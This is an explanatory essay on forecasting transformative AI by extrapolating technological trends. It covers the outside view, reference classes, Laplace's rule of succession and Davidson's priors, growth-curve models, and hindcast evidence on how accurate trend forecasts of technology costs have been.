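# Forecasting transformative AI by extrapolating technological trends

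## The outside view and the argument from a trend line

To extrapolate a trend, forecasters fit a curve to the past values of a quantity and extend it into the future. They have applied this method to artificial intelligence since the 1980s. At first they extended the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the human brain's computing power. More recently they have extended trends in AI systems' test scores and in the length of the tasks those systems can finish. They usually want to estimate the date of transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

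A forecaster can extrapolate a trend while knowing very little about how AI works, because extending a curve does not require a view on which discovery will bring the next improvement or who will make it. Psychologists who studied how people misjudge their own plans found reason to think that forecasters often do better when they leave such details out, though this may also be a weakness.

### The inside view and the outside view

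In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. It included experienced teachers, some of his students and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development who was dean of education at the Hebrew University. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had made a detailed outline, written a couple of chapters and taught a few trial lessons. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

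He then asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox said that about 40 per cent of them had never finished. He could not think of any that had finished in under seven years or needed more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox put it a little below average. They carried on anyway. The book took eight years, by which time the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody ever used it.

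Fox himself had written down about two years. Kahneman remarked in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking* (2007) that Fox had everything he needed to see that his estimate was ridiculous, but that this knowledge had not affected it.

The team had taken the inside view, forecasting from the particular causes, plans and mechanisms of their case. Fox's answer about the other teams supplied an outside view, a forecast from the record of similar past cases (the reference class) with no model of the case's internal workings. Kahneman and Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), blamed the inside view for overly optimistic forecasts because it anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. In the definition Kokotajlo quotes in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), someone who takes the outside view "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand" and looks at the statistics of the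 class. Kahneman credits himself and Amos Tversky with naming the two views, but Lovallo says in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that he and Kahneman came up with the terms around 1993.

The idea predates the terms "inside view" and "outside view". In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described an "internal" and an "external" approach to forecasting and distinguished singular from distributional information. For a publisher considering a new novel, singular information includes its author, style and plot, while distributional information concerns how novels sell. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. One result is the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience of late ones. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is partly arithmetic. A building is finished on time only if no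 delivery is late, no workers strike, the weather holds, and so on. Suppose there are ten such hazards, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring. The chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, even though each hazard alone looks too unlikely to plan for.

They did not propose throwing the expert's own judgment away. Their procedure starts from the average of the reference class and moves towards the expert's estimate only as far as such estimates deserve:

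corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. If a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and ρ is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 8,800. If the publisher's predictions have no predictive value, ρ is zero and the best forecast is the average.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in the curriculum case a fluke, and his argument rests on the general point that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. But Kahneman and Tversky doubted that every question has a usable class. They wrote that some problems are essentially unique, and one of their examples was the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. The date of transformative AI looks much more like that than like the sales of a novel. For hard cases, they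 suggested changing the question until there is something to count. The costs of very different development projects are hard to compare, for example, but the percentages by which those projects overran their budgets may not be. Trend extrapolation changes the question in a similar way, because there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to count but there are many records of technological trends.

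### Transformative AI and AGI

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* explains that this bar is much higher than in ordinary talk of "transformative technologies" or a "fourth industrial revolution". Forecasters who want a measurable criterion often use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth instead.

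Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. It also lists rival definitions, which differ a lot. Some compare the machine with a typical worker, others with the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

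The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Transformative AI* defines transformative AI by its effects and AGI by its capabilities. A system can meet one definition without meeting the other. Karnofsky deliberately allowed for systems that transform the world while lacking many human abilities. A system could also meet a definition of AGI inside the company that built it and change little outside for years. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three stages: the capability exists, then firms build it into widely used products, then society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

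Most of the curves that trend forecasters use record what AI systems can do or what it takes to build them. Extrapolating such a curve can at best predict when capable systems will exist. Predicting when those systems will transform the world requires a further assumption about how quickly people will put them to use.

### Doubling times, logarithmic axes and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, T, is the time it takes to double. If it stands at x₀ today, then after a time t it stands at

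x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/T)

A quantity that doubles every six months therefore grows fourfold in a year and about a thousandfold in five years, since ten doublings make 1,024. On an ordinary graph the curve hugs the bottom for most of its length and then shoots up. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upwards multiplies the value (1, 10, 100, 1,000), the same data lie on a straight line. Taking logarithms of both sides shows why:

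log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T

The right-hand side is a straight line in t with slope 1/T, so a line twice as steep has half the doubling time. Forecasters draw their graphs this way because they can extend the trend with a ruler and see any change of pace as a bend.

Turned around, the formula gives a date. The line reaches a level X after

t = T × log₂(X / x₀)

If the target level is a thousand times today's and the doubling time is six months, the trend reaches it in about five years. If the forecaster set the target ten times too low, correcting it adds only 3.3 doublings, or 20 months. Part of the method's appeal is that, when growth is fast, even a rough target gives a useful date. The date is more sensitive to the doubling time, because an error there stretches the whole wait. Raising the doubling time by just a third, from six months to eight, also adds 20 months, for a total of six years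 and eight months.

No physical quantity grows exponentially for ever, and the usual picture of growth that runs out is the S-curve, also called logistic or sigmoid:

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and t₀ is the inflection point, when the quantity reaches half its ceiling. The yearly increases grow until t₀ and shrink afterwards. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the curve is almost exactly an exponential with a doubling time of 0.69/k. The proportional growth rate is k(1 − x/L), so the quantity still grows at 99 per cent of its original rate when it is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, at half that rate at the halfway mark, and barely grows near the top. On a logarithmic axis, the S-curve starts as a straight line and then bends towards the horizontal. An exponential that matched the start of the curve would be about 1 per cent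 too high when the quantity is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, and twice the true value at the inflection point.

### The argument in four premises

With these pieces in place, the argument from a trend line runs as follows.

1. Past trends of this kind are a fair guide to what such trends do next.
2. The metric, meaning the quantity whose curve the forecaster extends, tracks what matters about AI.
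3. A known level of the metric, the threshold, marks transformative AI.
4. The curve will continue until it reaches the threshold.

Therefore transformative AI will arrive at about the date on which the curve crosses the threshold.

The argument takes the outside view only because it includes a claim about past trends, which is easy to omit. Kahneman's team also extrapolated, from how long their first two chapters had taken and how many were left, and Kahneman counts their forecast as a clear case of the inside view. The first chapters were easier than the rest, and the team's commitment was probably at its peak. Extrapolating from the early progress of a single project or technology has the same defect unless there is a record of how similar trends continued. Kokotajlo, for one, lists trend extrapolation separately from forecasting with a reference class. With a record of similar trends,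 the forecaster can generalize about how long trends persist. The simplest such rule is Lindy's law, by which a process about which one knows nothing else should last about as long again as it already has.

Choosing a metric usually involves a trade-off. Computing power is relatively easy to measure, but it is an input that can yield very different systems. Measures of performance are closer to ability, but they depend heavily on the choice of tasks. One such measure is the time horizon estimated by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability. Sarma and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once developers aim at it.

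Critics of the whole approach tend to object most strongly to the threshold. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses perplexity as its example. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text, and researchers can project it along a fairly straight line. But no one could have worked out which perplexity corresponds to which level of chess skill without building the system and checking. If that is true of chess, it is even more true of the ability to change the world.

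Someone can accept that most technological trends continue and still have a specific reason to expect this one to stop. The forecast date can also be too early by much more than it can be too late. A breakthrough brings the date forward by some years, but if improvement stops or nearly stops, the curve may never reach the threshold.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so Kahneman and Tversky's arithmetic about buildings applies to this argument too. A reader who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all four being true about a 41 per cent chance. If a premise fails, transformative AI might still arrive on the predicted date, but the trend line would no longer be a reason to expect it.

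### The case for extending the line

Forecasters who don't use a trend line often rely on a story, and stories about AI are easy to invent. An enthusiast can describe the two insights still needed to build transformative AI, and a sceptic can describe a missing ingredient that no one knows how to supply. Both accounts can sound convincing to people who know the field as well as Fox knew his. A forecaster who uses a trend line at least has to give numbers that others can check, and the line's slope doesn't depend on the forecaster's mood. But the forecaster still chooses the metric, the first year of data and the threshold, and wishful thinking can influence any of these choices.

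The method also requires no theory of intelligence. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that extrapolation cannot deliver a date because we understand intelligence poorly. A defender would reply that when understanding is poor, forecasts based on mechanisms deserve little trust, so the trend's record is the best evidence left. This reply seems right about where the trend will go next, but it does not answer the objection about the threshold.

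The critics concede that extending a trend line by another year or two often works reasonably well in practice if the line has been steady for many years. This concession covers only the value the line will reach, not what will happen in the world when it gets there.

Trend extrapolation is one of several methods in use. In the survey of the field by Sarma and colleagues (language models drafted most of the text, under human direction and checking) it stands beside four others:

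- Surveys ask AI researchers for dates or probabilities. They draw on direct knowledge, but the answers shift a great deal with the wording of the question.
- Crowd forecasting platforms and prediction markets pool many people's estimates and reward accuracy. They react quickly to news and have a good record on short-term questions, which may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.
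- Compute-centric models start from causes. Some estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, often by way of the brain, and project when it will be available; others model AI systems speeding up AI research. The assumptions are explicit, and modest changes to them can move the answer by decades.
- Scenarios trace a possible course of events. They suit sudden breaks of the kind that a smooth curve cannot contain.

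Sarma and colleagues credit trend extrapolation with using observable data and with letting forecasters check whether several separate trends agree. They see its main limitation as the assumption that those trends will continue.

Proponents of trend extrapolation also argue that the evidence for earlier dates is stronger when independent methods all move towards them. But these methods are only partly independent. Compute-centric models build in extrapolated trends in hardware and spending, and the researchers who answer surveys have presumably seen the same graphs as everyone else. If the trend lines are misleading, some of the other forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

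## Which past cases count as comparable

The argument's first premise is that past trends of this kind are a fair guide to what such trends do next, but it is hard to decide which trends count. Other curriculum teams were plainly the right comparison for Fox. Transformative AI has no such obvious class, so forecasters have to choose one, and their choices have produced dates centuries apart.

### What the research on the outside view supports

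The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Taboo “Outside View”* that people now use “outside view” to mean too many different things. He listed the uses he remembered from hundreds of conversations. Some people counted how often similar events had happened. Others extended a trend, deferred to expert surveys, averaged several methods with weights they had guessed, or moved a date later because they suspected enthusiasts of bias. Some thought the claim sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about one in five uses involved a reference class.

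The outside view owes its good reputation to experiments on cases with an obvious reference class. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes one in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they also said one day before, so repeating that answer would have given an almost perfect forecast. This is good evidence for consulting a record of near-identical cases, but not for guessing weights or distrusting strange claims. Kokotajlo complains that these habits get undeserved credibility from such experiments. He thinks each habit has its uses and asks people to name the one they are using.

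Kokotajlo lists trend extrapolation among the things people call the outside view, but also among the things people call the inside view when it comes with an argument for extending this trend rather than another. A forecast of transformative AI needs such an argument as its second premise, so the outside view's success with student essays cannot support the whole forecast.

Some readers of the essay defended the term "outside view." One reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to drop a word, and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved his own beliefs. Another kept "outside view" and "inside view" for the contrast between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either is better. Kokotajlo stood by the stronger version of his claim, as he saw no good evidence that the methods on his list are reliable because of something they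 share.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay that a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Kokotajlo agreed and added analogy to his list, describing it as a reference class with lower standards. Yudkowsky compares using a proper reference class to drawing another ball from the same bag, and gives the example of a student's next essay and the last three. He also accepts extending a line that has run straight for 20 years by another five, provided the forecaster remembers that straight lines sometimes break. He does not accept picking five historical events that all ended the same way and claiming that a sixth belongs with them.

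The test is weak when a class is very mixed, because almost anything fits into it. AI hardly stands out in a class of great changes that contains both the evolution of brains and the steam engine. But a forecast from such a class should have a very wide range, since the outcomes may vary as much as the members do, and three or four members are too few to measure that variation.

### Rival classes and causal models

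Yudkowsky calls the usual argument over which past cases are comparable "reference class tennis". A commenter on the forum LessWrong had classed the arrival of superhuman AI with beliefs in a coming new world, none of which, he said, had ever come true. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, grouped it with the beginnings of farming and industry and expected economic growth to speed up enormously. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the appearance of human design alongside natural selection, and would conclude that anyone who expected things to go on much as before would look foolish. In each case the forecast follows almost directly from the choice of class. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and draw only loose, qualitative conclusions.

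Hanson objected that he had never treated the growth record as conclusive. He thought the inside and outside views differ only by degree, and he judged a forecaster's categories by how well they had worked elsewhere. Because new theories are easy to invent, he argued, people should first try them on familiar matters, where they can check the results. He wanted Yudkowsky to show the track record of categories like "intelligence" and "self-improving". This demand is fair, but it applies to Hanson too. Economists have long used growth rates, though not to predict the next revolution on the scale of farming.

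Another way to settle the dispute over reference classes is to use a causal model instead wherever a good one exists. Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, argues that the outside view is ordinary induction. A statistician could predict a project's length from the budgets, team sizes and durations of earlier projects, and would find the planning fallacy in the data. The outside view helps when a model has left something out or when the forecaster is biased, but it adds nothing once a model explains the data well. Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once it is made a target, shows why it helps to know the mechanism. If a government pays factory managers by the number of shoes they make, they will find ways to raise the number without making more useful shoes. A central bank can target a figure for national output without this problem, because no shoe manufacturer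 gains by distorting its tiny share of the total. Someone who knew the law but not the mechanism behind it could not tell these two cases apart.

There is no comparable model of progress in AI. When a trend lacks a model, Armstrong advises asking whether an explanation is likely to exist. He thought Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, probably had one, since regular trends within a single technology usually do. He doubted that Hanson's growth record had one, because it has few data points, which may be hand-picked, and each transition seems to have its own causes. A commenter disagreed and suggested that the way innovations spread might explain all of the last three transitions.

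*Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) recommends using several reference classes, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result for what one knows about the case. For example, someone choosing a restaurant might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food, and then change plans after eating a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet. Muehlhauser would also replace "the outside view" with "an outside view", as a reminder that there are others. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman similarly advised looking at more than one class and thinking again if their statistics disagree. The statistics from different reference classes for AI disagree a great deal.

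### Laplace's rule and Davidson's priors

One of the simplest reference classes for AGI is the record of past attempts to build it, all of which have failed. The mathematician Laplace worked out what to expect from such a record. Suppose that each attempt, or trial, has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next trial fails too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To find the chance that the next m trials all fail, multiply:

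(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

Everything in the middle cancels. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

P = m / (n + m + 1)

Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year is a trial, there have been 70 failures by 2026, and the chance of success within the next 30 years is 30/101, or about 30 per cent. The table shows how this answer changes when the forecaster starts counting from a different year or counts research effort instead of years. For simplicity, the last two rows assume that the total amount of AI research ever done doubles every ten years.

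| What counts as a trial | Counting from | Failures so far | Trials by 2056 | Chance of AGI by 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1956 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| One year | 2000 | 26 | 30 | 53% |
| One year | 1800 | 226 | 30 | 12% |
| One researcher's work for a year | 1956 | E | 7E | 88% |
| One doubling of total research | 1956 | 7 | 3 | 27% |

Three doublings multiply the total by eight, so over the next 30 years researchers would do seven times as much work as everyone has done since 1956. A forecaster who treats each researcher-year as a trial assumes that an extra year of work is as likely to succeed late in the field's history as early on. A forecaster who counts doublings instead assumes that each further step takes about as much work as all the earlier ones together. Both rows use the same history, but the first assumption gives 88 per cent and the second gives 27 per cent.

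Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, began from this rule. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. With 64 failures by 2020, the rule gave a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected the figure because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 an even chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. He therefore replaced the starting chance of one half with a much lower one, 1/N. The formula becomes

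P = m / (N + n + m − 1)

and Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2. With N at 300, the chance by 2036 falls to 4 per cent. In the 30-year example above it falls to 7.5 per cent, and counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises it only to 8.5. The start date has almost stopped mattering, because a forecaster who expected the task to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. N now matters most, and Davidson had to get it from reference classes.

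He used four classes of comparable cases and considered the arguments from all of them fairly weak. He gave most weight to technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and tried to allow for the failures missing from such a list. This class gave him a minimum starting annual chance of AGI of 1 in 3,000, a conservative estimate of 1 in 300 and an optimistic one of 1 in 50. The best data came from notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 each year, but he doubted that settling a conjecture is much like building AGI. He derived a maximum of 1 in 130 from the rarity of inventions that transformed work and society. He used the fourth class, other ambitious technologies under development in 2020, to avoid predicting too many breakthroughs at once, and it gave a maximum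 of 1 in 100. He settled on 1 in 300. Moving from the first class's minimum to its optimistic estimate raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.5 to 12 per cent.

Davidson also measured trials by research effort, treating each 1 per cent increase in total researcher-years as one trial. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11 per cent a year, while the American research workforce as a whole had grown by about 4 per cent, so trials accumulated unusually fast in AI. This raised his central estimate for 2036 again, from 4 to 8 per cent. Counting increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system raised it to 15 per cent. After weighting the different versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance by 2100.

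By October 2026 no system had clearly met Davidson's definition. In the version that counts years, six more years without success have lowered the chance for the next year only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. His conservative scenario for spending had the largest training run costing $100 million by 2036, but in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that. The calculation also excludes the progress AI systems have made since 2021, because Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AGI is. He offered his figures as a starting point for people to update, so the 8 per cent is not a complete forecast today.

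### Hanson's survey of researchers

Starting in 2012, Hanson asked AI experts he met how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a fraction of the distance to human-level ability. *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reports that most put it below 10 per cent. Dividing 20 years by the fraction gives the total time needed at the same pace. A subfield that has covered 10 per cent of the way needs 200 years in all and has 180 left, while one that has covered 5 per cent has 380 left.

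The group later extrapolated the answers of all 15 or so experts in AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI). It assumed that each subfield would keep its average pace and that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. This gave a date of 2392, 372 years after 2020. The group asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016, and the same calculation on 107 answers gave 2056, 36 years after 2020.

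Experience explains part of the gap. Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in their subfield. In the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight people with that much experience implied 142 years, while those of people with less than ten years implied 24. Veterans may have been averaging recent, faster progress with a long slow period before it, and 67 per cent of the 2016 respondents said that progress was speeding up. Or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. The subfields also differed, since Hanson's sample included knowledge representation and analogical reasoning, which the 2016 survey lacked.

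AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* considers why asking experts what fraction of the distance has been covered can give later dates than asking them directly for a date. People may take an outside view of the first question and an inside view of the second. They may also measure the distance covered on one scale and judge acceleration on another. Or the fraction may be too hard to estimate, which seems a serious possibility because nobody had defined the distance.

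Although Hanson called his calculation an outside view, it projects a case from its own early progress, as the curriculum team's forecast does. Its weak point is the assumption of a constant pace. Within about a decade of the survey, language models had matched people on many tasks in natural language processing, one of the subfields Hanson asked about. That does not refute a forecast about the median subfield, and 2392 is a long way off, but an expert who answered "under 10 per cent in 20 years" about language would have been badly wrong about the next ten years.

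### Extrapolating world output

Hanson's other forecast uses the history of growth. As Yudkowsky summarizes it, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, farmers doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. These transitions shortened the doubling time by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 60. If the next transition shortens it by a similar factor, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson himself extrapolated a doubling time of one to two weeks, and in his 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he thought the change could come within a century.

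Yudkowsky objected that nobody should claim to know the next doubling time so precisely from so little evidence. The series also combines brain size, population and economic output, which are different quantities. By Yudkowsky's same-class test, the series is at best an analogy, because three transitions are too few to show how much such transitions vary.

Other forecasters fit one continuous curve to world output, Y, and let the growth rate rise with the size of the economy:

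dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b), with b greater than 0

Some growth models assume that more people have more ideas, which raise output, which feeds more people. If the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power b, output reaches infinity after 1/(b × g) years, where g is the current growth rate. If b is one half, that takes 67 years at a current growth rate of 3 per cent a year, and 40 years at 5 per cent. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a version with random shocks to estimates of output over some 12,000 years, and got a median date of 2047 for infinite output. He did not expect output to become infinite, but read the result as a sign that very fast growth is possible.

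Since the pandemic slump and rebound, world output has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years, and it shows no sign yet of the acceleration in the curve. An older forecast of the same type has done worse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population in the journal *Science* and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade because richer families had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. The world now has a little over eight billion people.

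Armstrong would replace the curve with this kind of causal knowledge. It also shows that Roodman's date can be right only if something takes over the role that population growth used to play. AI systems that do research might, since more output would pay for more of them. But this argument relies on a claim about what AI will be able to do, which the long record of growth cannot support.

The first premise is easier to defend with a narrower class of past cases. Many other technologies have shown steady trends in cost and performance similar to those in AI metrics, and forecasters can check how often extending those trends gave the right answer. This record is evidence about where an AI metric will go, but not about the threshold.

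## How accurate trend forecasts have been

Researchers test trend forecasts by hindcasting, which means extending a trend using only the data up to some past year and comparing the result with what happened next. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole series, because a formula with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any past data and still predict the next five years badly.

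Most of the evidence concerns the cost of making one unit of a product, such as a transistor, a tonne of polystyrene or a glass of beer. Cost misses many differences in quality (a modern television is very different from one made in the 1950s), but it lets researchers compare dozens of technologies by the same measure.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers in this field use "Moore's law" to mean that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, a broader sense than the doubling of transistors on a chip. Under Wright's law, which goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs, the cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent and total production doubles every three years, the cost falls by about 7 per cent a year, so its path over time also fits Moore's law.

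Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two rules and four others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data on cost and production. One of the four was based on economies of scale, with cost depending on the current year's output rather than on accumulated experience. For every technology and every possible starting year, they fitted each rule to the earlier data, forecast the later years and recorded the error on a logarithmic scale.

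Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate, though slightly worse at long horizons. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. For the remaining rules, the square root of the logarithmic error started at a sizeable level and grew by about 0.025 with each additional year ahead. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so choosing carefully among these rules helps a forecaster little, and knowing how erratic the particular technology has been helps much more.

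The two laws performed almost equally well because production itself tends to grow exponentially. Let x be cumulative production, growing at a rate g, and let w be the strength of the learning effect:

x = x₀ × e^(gt)

cost = a × x^(−w) = a × x₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

The last expression is Moore's law, with cost falling at the steady rate w × g. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in production for almost every technology in their data, and the measured rates of cost decline closely matched w × g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached a similar result with 51 products. They also showed that Wright's law should forecast better than Moore's law only if past production grew unevenly, because otherwise the data cannot separate the effect of experience from that of time. An earlier study by Alberth had found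 Wright's law vastly superior, so it is not settled that the two laws forecast about equally well.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth of production speeds up or slows down. If production in the example above took six years to double instead of three, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by under 4 per cent a year instead of 7, while Moore's law would predict no change. Almost all AI trend lines plot a metric against time, as Moore's law does. Forecasters who extend these lines assume, usually without saying so, that the money, computing power and research behind the metric will keep growing as they have. The original Moore's law likewise held only while the industry kept increasing its research effort.

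### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted a forecast that came with an honest margin of error. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is improving. The shock, n(t), is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Shocks in this model are permanent. If a shortage raises the cost by 10 per cent this year, next year's cost starts from the higher level. By contrast, someone who fits an ordinary regression line expects the cost to return to the line.

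To forecast τ years ahead, they average the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, multiply by τ and add the result to the latest value. The forecast can be wrong for two reasons. First, τ new shocks will arrive, each with variance K², and together they contribute τK². Second, the estimated drift is slightly off. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and because the forecaster multiplies the mistake by τ, it contributes τ²K²/m. Adding the two gives

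error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With seven years of data (eight annual figures, giving seven yearly changes), the bracket is 3 + 9/7, or 4.3, for a forecast three years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, about 2.1 K. For a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 100/7, or 24.3, and the typical error is 4.9 K. New shocks cause most of the error when the forecast covers fewer years than the data, and the misjudged slope causes most of it when the forecast covers more.

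Farmer and Lafond estimated μ and K for each of their technologies. The table applies the formula to five of them, assuming the forecaster has seven years of data and knows K exactly. It gives the error both as the factor by which the forecast cost is typically too high or too low and as the equivalent number of years of progress.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | K | Forecast fall in cost over 10 years | Typical error at 10 years | Same error in years of progress |
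|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 4,400-fold | 60-fold | 4.9 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 150-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.4 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 90-fold | 6.5-fold | 4.2 |
| Polystyrene | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 7.4 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 20 |

A forecast of DNA sequencing costs could be wrong by a factor of 60 and still predict when the cost would fall below a given level to within about five years, because the cost was falling so quickly. For aluminium, the forecast cost is good to within a factor of 1.5, but the cost changes so slowly that the forecast date is too uncertain to be useful. Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-improving technologies are more erratic, with K rising by about 0.76 for each extra 1.0 in the yearly rate of improvement. As a result, the typical error in a ten-year date for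 fast technologies is a little under four years, almost regardless of how fast they improve, and about a third of forecasts would miss by more.

When a forecaster averages yearly changes, the middle values cancel, so the estimated slope depends only on the first and last figures. If progress in AI is a random walk of this kind, data on fifty models released over seven years give no more precise an estimate of the slope than eight annual figures do. An ordinary regression would treat the fifty points as independent evidence, so its margin of error would be too narrow. METR's time-horizon series covers about seven years, with its earliest model dating from 2019.

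### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes, so that even short series could supply many tests. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

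They settled on the explanation that shocks tend to come in runs, so a good year is more likely to follow another good year. Adding this correlation to the model made the predicted errors match the actual errors at almost every forecast horizon. But they chose the strength of the correlation, 0.63, to produce that match, and averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only about 0.25. The match in the overall size of the errors is therefore no evidence for the model. It is more impressive that a single value worked across 20 horizons and dozens of technologies.

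For a forecaster with seven years of data, correlation of this strength raises the typical errors from 2.1 K and 4.9 K to about 2.6 K and 6.5 K. The forecaster must also estimate K from the same seven years, which raises the errors further, to roughly 3 K and 8 K. The typical error in the ten-year date for transistors therefore grows from two and a half years to about four.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts kept getting more accurate as they used longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes they tried in their main test. If technologies often changed course, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. But progress at long horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast. They could not distinguish this bias from chance up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, they found some evidence for it, from fewer technologies.

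### Which technologies leave long records

These results come from technologies that people kept making and measuring. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which left out any product that failed after four years, however promising it looked. The hindcasts can show how far a surviving technology departs from its trend, but they provide little evidence about how often technologies fail.

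Farmer and Lafond's filter used each technology's whole series to judge whether it had improved, including the years they then used to test the forecasts, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A technology that improved for a few years and then got worse might therefore have been dropped, along with its bad forecasts. The effect may be small, because several of the 13 technologies they dropped are commodities such as crude oil, petrol and maize, which had no steady price decline to extrapolate. But they also dropped nuclear electricity, whose cost rose while American experts kept forecasting about a third of the actual figure.

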